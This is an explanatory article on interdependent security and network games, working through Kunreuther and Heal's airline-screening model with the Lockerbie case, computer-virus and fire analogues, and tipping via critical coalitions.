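# Interdependent security and network design games

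## What makes security interdependent?

Interdependent security, a subject in economics and game theory, deals with cases where the safety of a person, firm or computer depends on what others spend on protection as well as on its own spending. The standard illustration is the bombing of Pan Am flight 103, which left London Heathrow for New York on 21 December 1988. A bomb in the hold exploded over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, killing all 259 people on board and 11 residents. Three Scottish judges found in the High Court of Justiciary's *Her Majesty's Advocate v Abdelbaset Ali Mohmed Al Megrahi* (January 2001) that the suitcase holding the bomb had started its journey on another airline. It left Malta unaccompanied on an Air Malta flight to Frankfurt, was transferred there to a Pan Am feeder flight, and was loaded into the hold of flight 103 at Heathrow.

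Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, used cases like this one to ask whether firms have enough reason to pay for protection when their risk depends on what other firms do. An airline that screens every bag its own passengers check in can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from another airline. Screening therefore protects it less than it would protect an airline that took no transfers. Kunreuther and Heal assigned payoffs to this choice and found that, at some screening costs, every airline will screen if the others do and none will if the others do not. They saw related problems in office computer networks, where a virus can spread from one machine to the rest, and in apartment blocks, where fire spreads from flat to flat.

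The Lockerbie bombing is good evidence that harm can cross from one airline to another, but weak evidence about why airlines might spend too little on security, so that argument has to rest on models. Kunreuther and Heal wrote that nobody inspected the suitcase at Frankfurt or Heathrow, but the court record conflicts with this account of Frankfurt. Pan Am x-rayed bags arriving there from other airlines, and its operator had examined the consignment that, according to the prosecution, included this suitcase. The judges heard that the security staff were poorly trained, and they doubted that the operator would have claimed to be able to spot explosives inside a radio-cassette player, where this bomb was hidden. The case also doesn't clearly show that the first airline was careless. Malta's airport had military guards, bag counts and a device for sniffing out explosives (though not one that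 would normally detect Semtex). Nobody explained how the suitcase got past these measures, which the judges called "a major difficulty for the Crown case", but they still convicted one Libyan defendant and acquitted the other. The US trial of another man, the alleged bomb builder, has yet to begin. A federal judge postponed it in August 2026 because of new evidence (CBS News, *Judge postpones U.S. trial for Libyan man accused in deadly 1988 Lockerbie*, 2026), and *Lockerbie bombing suspect's trial to start in 2027* (Combs, 2026) reports the new date.

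### The game and its boundaries

Laszka, Felegyhazi and Buttyan (2014), in *A Survey of Interdependent Information Security Games*, define the family of models. An interdependent security game has several players, selfish but not malicious, who each choose whether to invest in security or stay unprotected. Each player wants to keep down its spending and its own risk, and that risk depends on the investments of some or all of the other players. In symbols, player *i* chooses an investment *x*ᵢ, either a yes or no (1 or 0) or an amount, so as to minimise

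*L*ᵢ *f*ᵢ(**x**) + *C*ᵢ *x*ᵢ

Here *L*ᵢ is the loss if an incident happens, *C*ᵢ is the price of a unit of protection, and **x** is the list of all players' investments. The function *f*ᵢ is usually the probability that player *i* suffers the loss. All the interdependence comes from this function, because it depends on every player's investment and not just *x*ᵢ. Many models split it into direct risk, the chance that harm starts with the player itself, and indirect risk, the chance that harm reaches it from another player. Protection is partial if it removes only the direct risk, as when an airline screens its own passengers' bags, and complete if it removes both.

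The definition excludes a large related literature on games between a single defender and an attacker. A single defender must anticipate its attacker, but it bears all the losses and gets all the benefit of its own spending, so nobody else's neglect can undermine its security. In an interdependent security game, the problem arises among the defenders, even though they do not want to harm one another. The attacker need not be a player, and most of the models that Laszka and colleagues survey treat attacks as an external hazard with a given probability. Others include an attacker who reacts to the defences, and these still fit the definition if they have several defenders whose risks depend on one another. The basic model also assumes that players know the whole game, calculate correctly and care only about expected costs, though some papers relax these assumptions.

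Heal, Kunreuther and Orszag (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, use a narrower definition, in which the behaviour of others must affect both a firm's risk and its incentive to protect itself. Their example is a fictitious company, Be-Safe, with two divisions that each run a plant. A catastrophic accident at either plant bankrupts the whole company. If the first division invests in safety, its workers can still lose their jobs through an accident at the second. The investment therefore protects their jobs less than it would in a company with one plant, though it costs the same.

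### A yard with two shops

A small invented example is enough to introduce the game theory. Two shops keep their stock in a shared yard, and each expects to lose 8 a year to thieves (in thousands of pounds, say). Either shop can hire a night guard for 6. What a guard achieves depends on the layout:

- In a split yard, half of each shop's stock stands at the front and half at the back. Each guard covers one half, so each guard saves each shop 4.
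- In a yard with two gates, thieves come in by any gate without a guard. One guard saves nothing, and two guards stop all theft.
- In a yard with one gate, one guard stops all theft and a second adds nothing.

The table gives each shop's yearly cost, wages and expected theft together.

| Layout | Both hire | One hires (hirer / other) | Neither hires | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
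| Split yard | 6 each | 10 / 4 | 8 each | Neither hires |
| Two gates | 6 each | 14 / 8 | 8 each | Both hire, or neither does |
| One gate | 6 each | 6 / 0 | 8 each | Exactly one hires |

A *best response* is the choice that serves a player best, given what the others are doing. In a *Nash equilibrium* every player is making a best response, so none can gain by changing its choice alone. Players may still be able to gain by changing together. In the split yard, both shops would pay 6 instead of 8 if they hired together, but a shop that hires alone pays 10.

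A *dominant strategy* is a best response whatever the others do. In the split yard, not hiring is dominant because it costs a shop 4 rather than 6 if the neighbour hires, and 8 rather than 10 if the neighbour does not. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players follow their dominant strategies and end up worse off than if neither had. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe games with dominant strategies as unusual, because a player's best choice in most games depends on what everyone else does. The yard with two gates is the more common kind. A shop there should hire if its neighbour does, since hiring costs 6 and not hiring costs 8, but should not hire if its neighbour does not, since hiring then costs 14 and not hiring still costs 8.

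An *externality* is an effect of one player's choice on others that the chooser does not pay for or get paid for. A guard in the split yard is worth 4 to the shop that hires him and 4 to the neighbour. The total exceeds his wage of 6, but neither shop will hire him alone, which is *underinvestment*. *Free-riding* means leaving protection to others and enjoying the result, and Laszka and colleagues blame it for much of the general underinvestment in information security. Externalities can also be harmful. If a guard merely sent the thieves to the shop next door, each shop would ignore the damage to its neighbour when hiring, and the two might end up with more guards than they would jointly want.

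Whether protection spreads or discourages imitation depends on one further distinction. Choices are *strategic complements* if more protection by others makes a player want more itself, and *strategic substitutes* if it makes a player want less. Jackson and Zenou (2012), in *Games on Networks*, state this as a comparison of differences. Take a higher and a lower level of action for player *i*, with payoff *u*ᵢ. The game has strategic complements if

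*u*ᵢ(high, others high) − *u*ᵢ(low, others high) ≥ *u*ᵢ(high, others low) − *u*ᵢ(low, others low)

and strategic substitutes if the inequality runs the other way. With two gates, the theft that a shop prevents at its own expense rises from 0 to 8 once the neighbour hires, so guards are complements. With one gate it falls from 8 to 0, and they are substitutes. The split yard is the borderline case, since a guard saves his employer 4 whatever the neighbour does. Each shop's losses there depend on the other's choice but its incentives do not, so the split yard meets the survey's definition of an interdependent security game and fails the one in the Brookings brief.

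The distinction also affects how easy it is to find an equilibrium. Jackson and Zenou give a simple procedure for games in which players have finitely many options and their choices are complements. Everyone starts at the highest level of action, then each player moves to their highest best response, and this repeats until nobody moves. The result is the equilibrium with the most action. Starting from the lowest level and working upwards finds the equilibrium with the least. The procedure is not guaranteed to work for games of substitutes, some of which have no equilibrium unless players can randomise. If they can, John Nash's 1950 theorem, which appears in the University of Pennsylvania's *Introduction to Game Theory*, guarantees at least one equilibrium for any number of players.

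*Social welfare* is the sum of all players' payoffs, so when the payoffs are costs, the best outcome is the one with the lowest total. The *price of anarchy* is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by that lowest total. In the split yard it is 16/12, or about 1.33. It is also 16/12 with two gates, but the remedy is different because the best outcome is also an equilibrium, and each shop needs only some assurance that the other will hire. With one gate the ratio is 6/6, the lowest possible value, even though one shop pays for everything. (Laszka and colleagues record the criticism that social optima are not necessarily fair.) That ratio counts only equilibria in which neither shop randomises. There is another equilibrium in which each shop hires with probability 1/4, since either choice then costs a shop 6 on average. If it is included, the expected total is 12 and the price of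 anarchy is 2. A quoted price of anarchy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which equilibria it covers.

### Who is exposed to whom

With more than two players, a model must specify who can harm whom, and a network does this. Easley and Kleinberg (2010), in *Graphs*, define the basic terms. A *node* is one of the things in the network, here usually a player. A *link* (they call it an edge) joins two nodes and makes them neighbours. Links can have a direction, which is useful for modelling baggage transfers because bags may pass from one airline to another without any passing back. A node's *degree* is its number of neighbours. A *path* is a sequence of nodes, each linked to the next. A *component* is a group of nodes with a path between every two of them and no link to any node outside the group.

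A player's degree can suggest much less exposure than the size of their component does. Easley and Kleinberg reproduce a map of romantic relationships in an American high school over 18 months, in which one component contains a large share of the students. A student with only one partner has degree one but may still belong to that component, where an infection could reach them along many paths.

Three network shapes come up often. A *tree* is a connected network without cycles, so exactly one path joins any two nodes. A *star* is a tree in which one central node is linked to every other node. A *clique* is a group of nodes in which every pair is linked. Connecting five nodes takes four links in a star or any other tree, and ten in a clique. Suppose one node buys complete protection, so that harm can no longer pass through it. If that node is the centre of the star, the other four become isolated,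 and an infection that starts at one of them stops there. In the clique, the other four can still infect each other, whichever node is protected. Extra links can keep a network connected when a cable fails, but a virus could also spread along them. The Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, had 13 sites in December 1970, and its builders put every link on a cycle so that the failure of any one cable would cut nobody off.

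Links mean different things in different models. In the games that Jackson and Zenou study, a player's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours. In one example, a player is satisfied if it or any neighbour acts, and would rather pay to act than have none of them act. On a star with four outer nodes, this game has two equilibria. Either the centre pays and the others free-ride, or all four outer nodes pay and the centre free-rides, at four times the total expense. In models of contagion, harm travels along links, so a player's risk may depend on every player it is connected to, directly or indirectly.

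### Protecting, designing and linking

In the simplest models, the network is fixed and players choose only how much to protect themselves. For example, an airline takes its transfer partners as given and decides whether to buy scanners. Jackson and Zenou cover only games on fixed networks and leave network formation to other surveys.

A designer, perhaps a regulator or the owner of a computer system, may also choose which nodes to connect before any player decides on protection. The designer cares about the total loss across the network, so externalities between players do not distort its decision. But it may be unable to control how much the players then spend on protection, and a layout that would be safe if everyone protected themselves could be a poor choice if they don't.

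Often the players, not a designer, build the links. Two airlines that agree to exchange bags each weigh the extra passengers against the extra risk to their own planes. If bags can pass through several carriers, the agreement also exposes airlines further along the path that had no say in it. Forming a link can therefore impose an externality, just as failing to install a scanner can.

Link choices and protection choices can also affect each other. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that airlines with good security could announce that they will not accept passengers or bags from airlines without it. This would cut a link to change how much the other airline spends on protection. Heal and colleagues propose that the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, make such refusals a rule for its members, but note that not every airline belongs to it. An airline that refuses bags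 also loses revenue, since each bag belongs to a paying passenger.

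## When does one player's neglect make protection pointless for others?

In Kunreuther and Heal's model, an airline pays *c* per trip to screen the bags that its own passengers check in. If it does not screen, it runs a direct risk *p* on each trip of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane, and a risk *q* of loading a bomb that is transferred to another airline's plane and destroys it. A destroyed plane costs its owner *L*. Screening removes both risks, but the airline is still exposed to bombs in bags transferred from other airlines, which the model assumes there is no time to check.

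Kunreuther and Heal also assume that damage is *non-additive*, which means that two bombs on one plane do no more harm than one. Their main result depends on this assumption, which they justify partly on the grounds that bombings are too rare for anyone to reasonably consider more than one.

### Two airlines

With two identical airlines, each one's expected cost per trip depends on both decisions.

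| | The other screens | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| **It screens** | *c* | *c* + *qL* |
| **It does not** | *pL* | *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL* |

The factor (1 − *p*) is in the last cell because damage is not additive. A bomb from the other airline adds to the loss only if a bomb in the airline's own bags has not already destroyed the plane.

If the other airline screens, screening is worthwhile when *c* < *pL*, just as it would be for an airline with no transfers. If the other does not screen, the condition is

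*c* + *qL* < *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL*

which simplifies to

*c* < *pL*(1 − *q*)

The other airline's failure to screen therefore reduces the maximum value of screening from *pL* to *pL*(1 − *q*). The difference, *pqL*, comes from trips on which bombs would have come through both airlines. Screening achieves nothing on those trips, because the transferred bomb destroys the plane anyway.

If losses did add up, the last cell would be *pL* + *qL*, and screening would be worth *pL* whatever the other airline did. The airlines would then be like the shops in the split yard, whose incentives were independent even though their losses were not. Later work by the same two economists, described by Laszka and colleagues, covers the cases in between with a number α that ranges from 0, where losses add up fully, to 1, where they do not add up at all. With α, the second condition becomes *c* < *pL*(1 − α*q*),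 so the effect of neglect on incentives is proportional to α.

In their April 2002 version, Kunreuther and Heal defined *q* as the chance that an airline transfers a dangerous bag once it has accepted one. On that definition, the risk to the other airline would be *q* multiplied by the chance of accepting such a bag, and the *qL* in the table would be too large. The December 2002 draft defines *q* as the chance that an airline both accepts a dangerous bag and transfers it, which fits the table.

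### One example at every screening cost

Kunreuther and Heal's example sets *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.1 and *L* = 1,000. Screening is then worth 200 to an airline if the other airline screens and 180 if the other does not. If neither screens, each expects to lose 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 280. The values 180, 200 and 280 divide the possible screening costs into four ranges.

| Cost of screening | What the airlines do in equilibrium | What would cost them least in total |
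|---|---|---|
| Below 180 | Both screen | Both screen |
| 180 to 200 | Both screen, or neither does | Both screen |
| 200 to 280 | Neither screens | Both screen |
| Above 280 | Neither screens | Neither screens |

Having only one of them screen never minimizes the pair's total cost. That total would be *c* + 300, compared with 2*c* if both screen and 560 if neither does. The last two totals average *c* + 280, so at least one of them is always below *c* + 300.

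Kunreuther and Heal work through a cost of 185. An airline pays 185 if both screen, 285 if it screens alone, 200 if only the other screens and 280 if neither does. Each does best by copying the other. This is a *coordination game*, in which the players' interests agree about which equilibrium is better but nothing guarantees that they will reach it. An airline that is unsure of the other can work out how much confidence it needs. If it thinks the other will screen with probability *s*, screening is worth 180 + 20*s*, so at a cost of 185 it should screen if *s* is above 1/4. At a cost of 195 it needs *s* to be above 3/4. (There is also an equilibrium in which both randomise with exactly these probabilities. It is unstable, because the slightest extra confidence would lead both to screen.)

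If screening instead costs 240, each airline pays 240 when both screen and 280 when neither does, so both still gain by screening together. But an airline that expects the other to screen would pay only 200 by not screening. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so confidence in the other airline no longer helps. The bad equilibrium does less harm in this example than it does when screening costs 185 and reassurance could prevent it. The price of anarchy is 560/480, or about 1.17, at a cost of 240, and 560/370, or about 1.51, at a cost of 185.

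All of this applies to airlines with equal costs. If one airline's cost is above 200 and the other's is below 180, there is an equilibrium in which only the airline with the lower cost screens.

### From two airlines to many

With *n* airlines, the model assumes that a transferred bomb is equally likely to go to any of the other *n* − 1, so each unscreened airline destroys a particular other airline's plane with probability *q*/(*n* − 1). Take an airline that screens when nobody else does. With three airlines, a bomb may reach it from the second with probability *q*/2. If that doesn't happen, one may still reach it from the third, with probability (1 − *q*/2)*q*/2. Kunreuther and Heal add up such terms for any *n*, but it is quicker to start from the chance that no bomb arrives from anywhere, which is [1 − *q*/(*n* − 1)] multiplied by itself *n* − 1 times. The expected loss that the others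 impose is therefore

*X*(*n*, 0) = {1 − [1 − *q*/(*n* − 1)]ⁿ⁻¹} *L*

The 0 means that none of the others screens. If *k* of them do, the exponent falls to *n* − 1 − *k*.

Kunreuther and Heal's first proposition gives this formula and its limit. As *n* grows, *X*(*n*, 0) falls towards (1 − e^(−*q*))*L*, where e is about 2.718. In the example it falls from 100 with two airlines to 95.7 with ten, and never goes below 95.2. It falls because, with more than two airlines, two bombs can arrive on the same plane, where the second does no further damage. Kunreuther and Heal explain the fall by saying that a transferred bag is less likely to reach any particular airline when there are more of them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the number of airlines sending bags rises in the same proportion, so the expected number of bombs arriving stays at *q*.

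An airline that screens pays *c* + *X*, and one that does not pays *pL* + (1 − *p*)*X*. Screening is worthwhile if

*c* < *p*(*L* − *X*)

This condition means that neglect by others destroys a fraction *X*/*L* of the value of an airline's own protection, because *X*/*L* is the probability that a bomb from elsewhere will reach the plane anyway. With many airlines and *q* = 1, that fraction is about 63%, the most it can be in a large group. Even this is an extreme case, because *p* + *q* is the chance that an unscreened bag explodes somewhere and cannot exceed 1, so a *q* of 1 would leave no direct risk to screen for. Heal and Kunreuther's *You Only Die Once* (2003) gives 63% as the share of the benefit that remains, and their *Game Theory and Interdependencies* repeats it, but the share that remains in the model is 37%.

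Their second proposition is that identical airlines all make the same choice in any equilibrium without randomising. Suppose instead that *k* airlines screen and the rest do not, where 1 ≤ *k* < *n*. Each airline that screens finds it worth the cost when *k* − 1 others screen, while each airline that does not screen finds it not worth the cost when *k* others screen. But the choices are strategic complements, meaning that screening is worth more when more of the others screen, in this case because *X* is then smaller. Screening is therefore worth more to the airlines that do not screen than to those that do, and since their costs are the same, the two choices cannot both be right.

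The game with *n* identical airlines therefore has three cases, as it did with two. All of them screen if *c* is below *p*(*L* − *X*), none does if it is above *pL*, and either outcome is an equilibrium in between. With ten airlines in the example, both equilibria exist when *c* is between 180.9 and 200. From 200 to about 276.5, the airlines face a prisoner's dilemma. The upper limit is the amount each airline expects to lose if nobody screens.

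These figures differ from those in the December 2002 draft. The draft gives *X*(10, 0) as 19.1, which is actually *pX*, though the threshold of 180.9 that follows is correct. A later passage gives the threshold as 80.9, apparently from subtracting 19.1 from 100, the value of *pL* in the April example. The draft also once gives the range with two equilibria as *pL* < *c* < *pL*(1 − *q*), which no cost can satisfy. The correct order appears a few pages later.

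### How common is the coordination problem?

The prisoner's dilemma covers a wider range of costs than coordination failure whenever the direct risk *p* is less than one half, whatever the number of players. Coordination can fail when the cost is between *p*(*L* − *X*) and *pL*, a range of width *pX*. The prisoner's dilemma arises when the cost is between *pL* and *pL* + (1 − *p*)*X*, a range of width (1 − *p*)*X*. In the two-airline example, the second range is four times as wide as the first.

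With realistic probabilities for a bombing, the difference becomes enormous. If *p* is two in a million, *q* is one in a million and a lost plane costs $1 billion, screening is worth $2,000 per trip to an airline when the other screens and a fifth of a cent less when the other does not. There are two equilibria only if the cost of screening falls within that fifth of a cent, whereas the prisoner's dilemma extends from $2,000 to almost $3,000. Kunreuther and Heal describe the two equilibria as arising for a wide range of costs and risks, but for two airlines deciding trip by trip they would hardly ever arise. If bombings are rare enough that only single occurrences matter, they are also too rare for another airline's neglect to have much effect on the value of screening, and the problem that remains is an ordinary externality.

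The risk should arguably be measured over years instead of a single trip, because screening equipment lasts for years and a bombing can put an airline out of business, as Kunreuther and Heal's April version says of Pan Am. Over a decade *q* would be larger, but the fraction of screening's value lost would still be no more than the chance that another airline's bomb arrives in that time. A 1% chance per decade would therefore reduce the value of screening by at most 1%.

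### Bombs, viruses and fires

The coordination problem is much more serious for computers. Heal and Kunreuther compare airline security to the children's game of pass the parcel. A bomb can move from one airline to another, but it explodes once and destroys one plane. A virus can copy itself to every address on an infected machine and still damage that machine. In the computer version of the model, an unprotected computer can therefore infect each of the others with probability *q*, instead of the *q*/(*n* − 1) for airlines.

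Both versions fit one formula for the probability *f*ᵢ that player *i* suffers a loss, which Laszka and colleagues give (where *x* is again 1 for investing and 0 for not):

*f*ᵢ(**x**) = (1 − *x*ᵢ)*p*ᵢ + [1 − (1 − *x*ᵢ)*p*ᵢ] × [1 − ∏(1 − (1 − *x*ⱼ)*q*ⱼᵢ)]

The symbol ∏ means that the terms for all the other players *j* are multiplied together, and *q*ⱼᵢ is the chance that harm passes from *j* to *i*. For computers, with every *q*ⱼᵢ equal to *q*, the expected loss from others when none of them is protected is

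*X*(*n*, 0) = [1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹] *L*

*X* rises with *n* and approaches *L*. Protection is worth *p*(*L* − *X*), so its value to a computer surrounded by unprotected machines approaches zero. With the numbers from the airline example, the two cases start out identical and then diverge.

| Number of players | Airlines: loss from others | Airlines: value of own protection | Computers: loss from others | Computers: value of own protection |
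|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 180 | 100 | 180 |
| 10 | 95.7 | 180.9 | 612.6 | 77.5 |
| 50 | 95.3 | 180.9 | 994.3 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 95.2 | 181.0 | 1,000 | 0 |

*All values assume that none of the others is protected.*

In their April version, Kunreuther and Heal concluded that protection which costs anything can never be a dominant strategy if one infected player can infect all the others. This is true only in the limit as the number of players grows. Among ten computers, protection is still dominant if it costs less than 77.5. The result also doesn't rule out an equilibrium in which everyone is protected, since protection is worth 200 to a computer whose neighbours all have it, however many there are. With 50 computers and a cost of 10, full protection and no protection are both equilibria. Each owner pays 10 under full protection and expects to lose about 995 under none.

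This collapse takes a lot of neglect. If only one of the 50 computers is unprotected, protection is still worth 180 to each of the other 49, because a single unprotected neighbour removes only a fraction *q* of its value. Kunreuther and Heal write that one unprotected machine can endanger a whole network. In the model it can, but it makes everyone else's protection almost pointless only if *q* is close to 1. If *p* and *q* were both 0.9, for instance, protection would be worth 900 next to a protected machine and 90 next to an unprotected one.

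The model is too optimistic about viruses in one respect. As Laszka and colleagues point out, harm in the model travels only one step, from an unprotected player to another player, so a protected computer that catches a virus from a neighbour does not pass it on. If it did, protecting one machine would help the others less than the formula implies.

Fire falls between the bomb and the virus, because it can damage many flats but not usually a whole building. The insurance agent for Heal's own building told him that a serious fire usually destroys the floor where it starts, damages two floors above with smoke and flames, and damages two below with the water used to put it out. If *m* unprotected flats are close enough to spread fire to a flat with sprinklers, the loss they impose is [1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ]*L*. This loss depends on the number of flats within reach, so a tall building need not be worse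 than a short one. With the same numbers as before and four flats within reach, sprinklers would be worth about 131, whether the building had 20 flats or 500.

Bankruptcy, the danger in the Be-Safe example, is closer to the virus, because one division can ruin all the others at once. Kunreuther and Heal mention Barings, the bank that collapsed because of one trader in its Singapore branch. A firm at least has a head office that can set rules for all its divisions, although they doubt that this always works when the divisions are very independent.

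### How much depends on the assumptions?

The direction of the result depends on the assumption that airlines cannot check transferred bags. Kunreuther and Heal note that El Al did check them. If screening covered every bag, an airline in the example would save the full 280 by screening when its partner did not, compared with 200 when its partner did. Neglect by others would then strengthen the case for protection, as it can with vaccination.

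Other assumptions matter less. The airlines in the model are *risk-neutral*, so they would not pay extra to avoid uncertainty. Suppose instead that each has wealth of 2,000 and values wealth by its square root, a standard way to represent dislike of risk. In the two-airline example, an airline would then pay up to about 227 for screening if the other screened and about 197 if it did not. Both figures are higher than before, so the airlines are readier to screen. The first rises more because screening removes all the risk when the other airline also screens, and this widens the range of screening costs with two equilibria from 20 to about 31.

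Investment is all or nothing in the model, though a real airline could screen some of its bags. Allowing this makes no difference if screening half the bags costs half as much and removes half the risk, because if the first bag is worth screening, so is the last. It does matter if an airline can start with the most suspicious bags, so that each further pound achieves less. Laszka and colleagues describe a two-player model of this kind by Böhme, in which equilibrium spending is below the social optimum whenever there is any interdependence. Kunreuther and Heal's airlines, by contrast, make the efficient choice whenever screening costs less than 180, which seems to be because they can only screen every bag or none.

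The model also assumes that every airline knows all the costs and probabilities. Laszka and colleagues consider this especially unrealistic in computer security, where the threat is almost always unknown and it is hard to measure how well a firewall works. But ignorance can sometimes improve the outcome. An airline that forgot about transferred bags would compare *c* with *pL* and screen at any cost below 200. If both airlines made this mistake, they would reach the better equilibrium at every cost where well-informed airlines might fail to.

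Finally, *p* and *q* are fixed, so the airlines' actions don't affect how often anyone tries to plant a bomb, or where. This is reasonable for accidental fires, but Heal and Kunreuther call it a simplification for terrorism, since an attacker will look for the airline with the weakest security. They later found that airlines are more likely to invest when the probabilities respond to security in this way, because each airline that improves its security makes attacks on the rest more likely. *Interdependent defense games with applications to internet security* (2018) goes further and replaces the fixed probabilities with an attacker who chooses deliberately.

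## Can a few players tip the rest, and which ones?

Suppose screening costs each of the two airlines in the earlier example 190. Screening is worth 200 to an airline if the other screens and 180 if the other does not, so there are two equilibria, and the airlines may be stuck in the one where neither screens. If a regulator offers the first airline a subsidy of just over 10, its net cost falls below 180, so it does best to screen whatever the other airline does. Screening is then worth 200 to the second airline, which pays the full 190 without a subsidy. The total cost to the pair falls from 560 to 380.

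*Tipping* happens when a change by a few players makes it worthwhile for all the rest to change. The economist Thomas Schelling made the idea well known in the 1970s, when he used it to explain sudden changes in the racial make-up of neighbourhoods.

The subsidy need not last. Once the second airline screens, the first would keep screening at its own expense, because screening would cost it 190 and stopping would cost it 200. The regulator could also promise to pay only if the second airline failed to screen. If both airlines believed the promise, the regulator would never have to pay. The first airline might also start screening without a subsidy. It would pay 290 on a trip where it screened alone, compared with 280 if neither screened, but if the second airline saw this and followed, the first would pay only 190 on every later trip. Heal and Kunreuther (2010) make the same point about a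 similar game, in which tipping the others is a losing move in a single round but the player who makes it can recover the loss in later rounds.

### Unequal airlines

When players are identical, it doesn't matter which ones a regulator persuades, but the regulator may have to persuade many of them. With ten identical airlines and a screening cost of 190, an airline will screen only if at least five others do, so the regulator needs five. With 50 computers and protection that costs 10, it needs 21.

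A smaller group may be enough if some players endanger the others much more than the rest do. Heal and Kunreuther therefore give every airline its own screening cost *c*ᵢ and every pair of airlines its own risk. They write *p*ᵢⱼ for the chance that airline *i* accepts a bomb that explodes on airline *j*, so *p*ᵢᵢ is airline *i*'s direct risk. If the airlines in a set *K* screen, the most that airline *i* should pay for screening is

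*c*ᵢ(*K*) = *p*ᵢᵢ *L* ∏(1 − *p*ⱼᵢ)

where the product covers every other airline *j* that does not screen. It is the probability that none of them sends airline *i* a bomb. Each airline that starts to screen removes a number below 1 from the product, so the threshold *c*ᵢ(*K*) can only rise. Choices are therefore still strategic complements, and the results on tipping depend on this.

Nobody screening is an equilibrium if every airline's screening cost is above its threshold when no others screen. Everybody screening is an equilibrium if every airline's cost is below *p*ᵢᵢ*L*. If both conditions hold, every airline is better off when all screen, since each pays less than *p*ᵢᵢ*L* to screen but would expect to lose at least *p*ᵢᵢ*L* if nobody did.

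In their 2004 general model, Kunreuther and Heal give an example with a loss of 1,000 and three airlines, the third of which is the dangerous one.

| | Airlines 1 and 2 | Airline 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct risk | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Risk to each other airline | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Cost of screening | 85 | 200 |
| Value of screening if no other airline screens | 63 | 162 |
| Value of screening if both others screen | 100 | 200 |

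At first nobody screens. If a regulator or trade association makes airline 3 screen, the value of screening to each of the other two rises from 63 to at least 90. Screening costs each of them 85, so both then screen, whatever the other does. The expected cost falls from 433 to 85 for airlines 1 and 2, and from 352 to 200 for airline 3. Airline 3 would need a payment of just over 38 to screen alone. Airlines 1 and 2 each save 348, so they could profitably make that payment themselves. Heal and Kunreuther (2005), in *IDS Models of Airline Security*, discuss trade associations as one way to deal with this kind of externality.

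Airline 1 could not have tipped the others. If it alone screened, screening would be worth 70 to airline 2 and 180 to airline 3, less than the cost to either of them. In this example, screening is worth 200 to airline 3 when the others screen, which is exactly what it costs. If the cost were any higher, airline 3 would stop screening as soon as the requirement or payment ended.

Sometimes the others follow one at a time, which Kunreuther and Heal call *cascading*. Suppose that screening costs airline 2 95 instead of 85. When airline 3 screens, screening is worth 90 to each of the others, which is enough for airline 1 but not for airline 2. Once airline 1 has followed, it is worth 100 to airline 2, which then follows too. (Kunreuther and Heal have airline 2 move first, but their numbers imply the opposite order.)

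### Who belongs in the smallest coalition?

A *critical coalition* is a group of players whose switch to protection makes all the others follow, and a *minimum critical coalition* is one with the fewest possible members. To find one, it helps to know how much each player affects the others. Starting from no screening, if airline *i* begins to screen, the threshold for airline *j* rises by

*p*ⱼⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ *L* ∏(1 − *p*ₖⱼ)

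where the product covers all airlines *k* other than *i* and *j*. When airline 3 screens in the example, this is 0.1 × 0.3 × 1,000 × 0.9 = 27, which is the rise from 63 to 90.

Kunreuther and Heal simplify the problem by assuming that each player imposes the same externality on every other player, and that the players' ranking by externality doesn't depend on who is already protected. They conclude that the minimum critical coalition consists of the players at the top of this ranking. Each coalition member narrows the gap between an outsider's cost and its threshold, and because choices are complements, players who follow later can't widen it. Choosing the players who narrow it most should therefore close every outsider's gap with the fewest members.

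Heal and Kunreuther call the assumption of equal effects implausible for airlines, though realistic for computer networks, where an infected machine can reach all the others. Without this assumption, a player may greatly affect some players and not affect others at all. Heal and Kunreuther (2006), in *Supermodularity and Tipping*, explain that a regulator could then find the smallest coalition that can tip the rest by checking every order in which players might switch, but the number of orders grows so quickly with the number of players that this soon becomes impractical.

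Even if the assumption holds, the ranking has another weakness, because it measures how much players influence others but not how reluctant they are to act themselves. In a ten-player game from Heal and Kunreuther's 2010 paper, player 1 gets 0.91 from doing nothing, player 2 gets 1.82, and so on up to player 10, who gets 9.1. A player who acts gets 1 for each of the others who also acts. All ten have the same influence, so they tie in the ranking, but only player 10 can tip the rest. If player 10 acts, player 1 gets 1 by following, which is more than 0.91. Player 2 can then get 2 instead of 1.82, and the cascade continues up to player 9. If anyone else starts, player 10 never joins, because acting can bring it at most 9.

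Player 10 is an extreme case, since it would stay out even if all the others acted, but the problem can arise without such a player. If the payoffs for doing nothing were 0.89, 1.78 and so on up to 8.9, player 10 would join nine others, and everybody acting would be an equilibrium. Players 9 and 10 could then each tip the rest, but players 1 to 8 still could not. A regulator therefore has to look for players who are hard to persuade as well as influential ones. Heal and Kunreuther recognised part of this in 2003, when they noted that the coalition has to include any firm that would never invest by choice.

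### Is the smallest coalition the cheapest?

Kunreuther and Heal also claim that the cheapest critical coalition is always a minimum one, and they repeat the claim in the abstract of *Modeling Interdependent Risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007). They assume that each member must be paid as if it were the only one to switch, so player *i* costs *c*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ(∅), where ∅ means that nobody else is protected. They argue that if the cheapest coalition were not a minimum one, it would have a member who could leave without stopping the others from following. Dropping that member would save money, so the coalition could not have been the cheapest.

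This proves that the cheapest coalition has no unnecessary members, but not that it has the fewest. A coalition of two may need both members and still cost less to persuade than a single player who could tip the rest alone. This happens in the example with three airlines if screening costs 71 for airlines 1 and 2 and 199 for airline 3. Airline 3 can still tip the others alone, and persuading it costs 199 − 162 = 37. Airlines 1 and 2 can tip airline 3 only if both screen, and persuading them costs 8 each, or 16 in total. The minimum critical coalition is airline 3, but the cheapest is airlines 1 and 2. The claim does hold if every player costs the same to persuade.

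The regulator could save more by approaching the airlines in turn. Once it pays airline 1 just over 8 to screen, screening is worth 70 to airline 2, which then needs a payment of only a little over 1 to screen too. The total is about 9 instead of 16.

### Finding the equilibria

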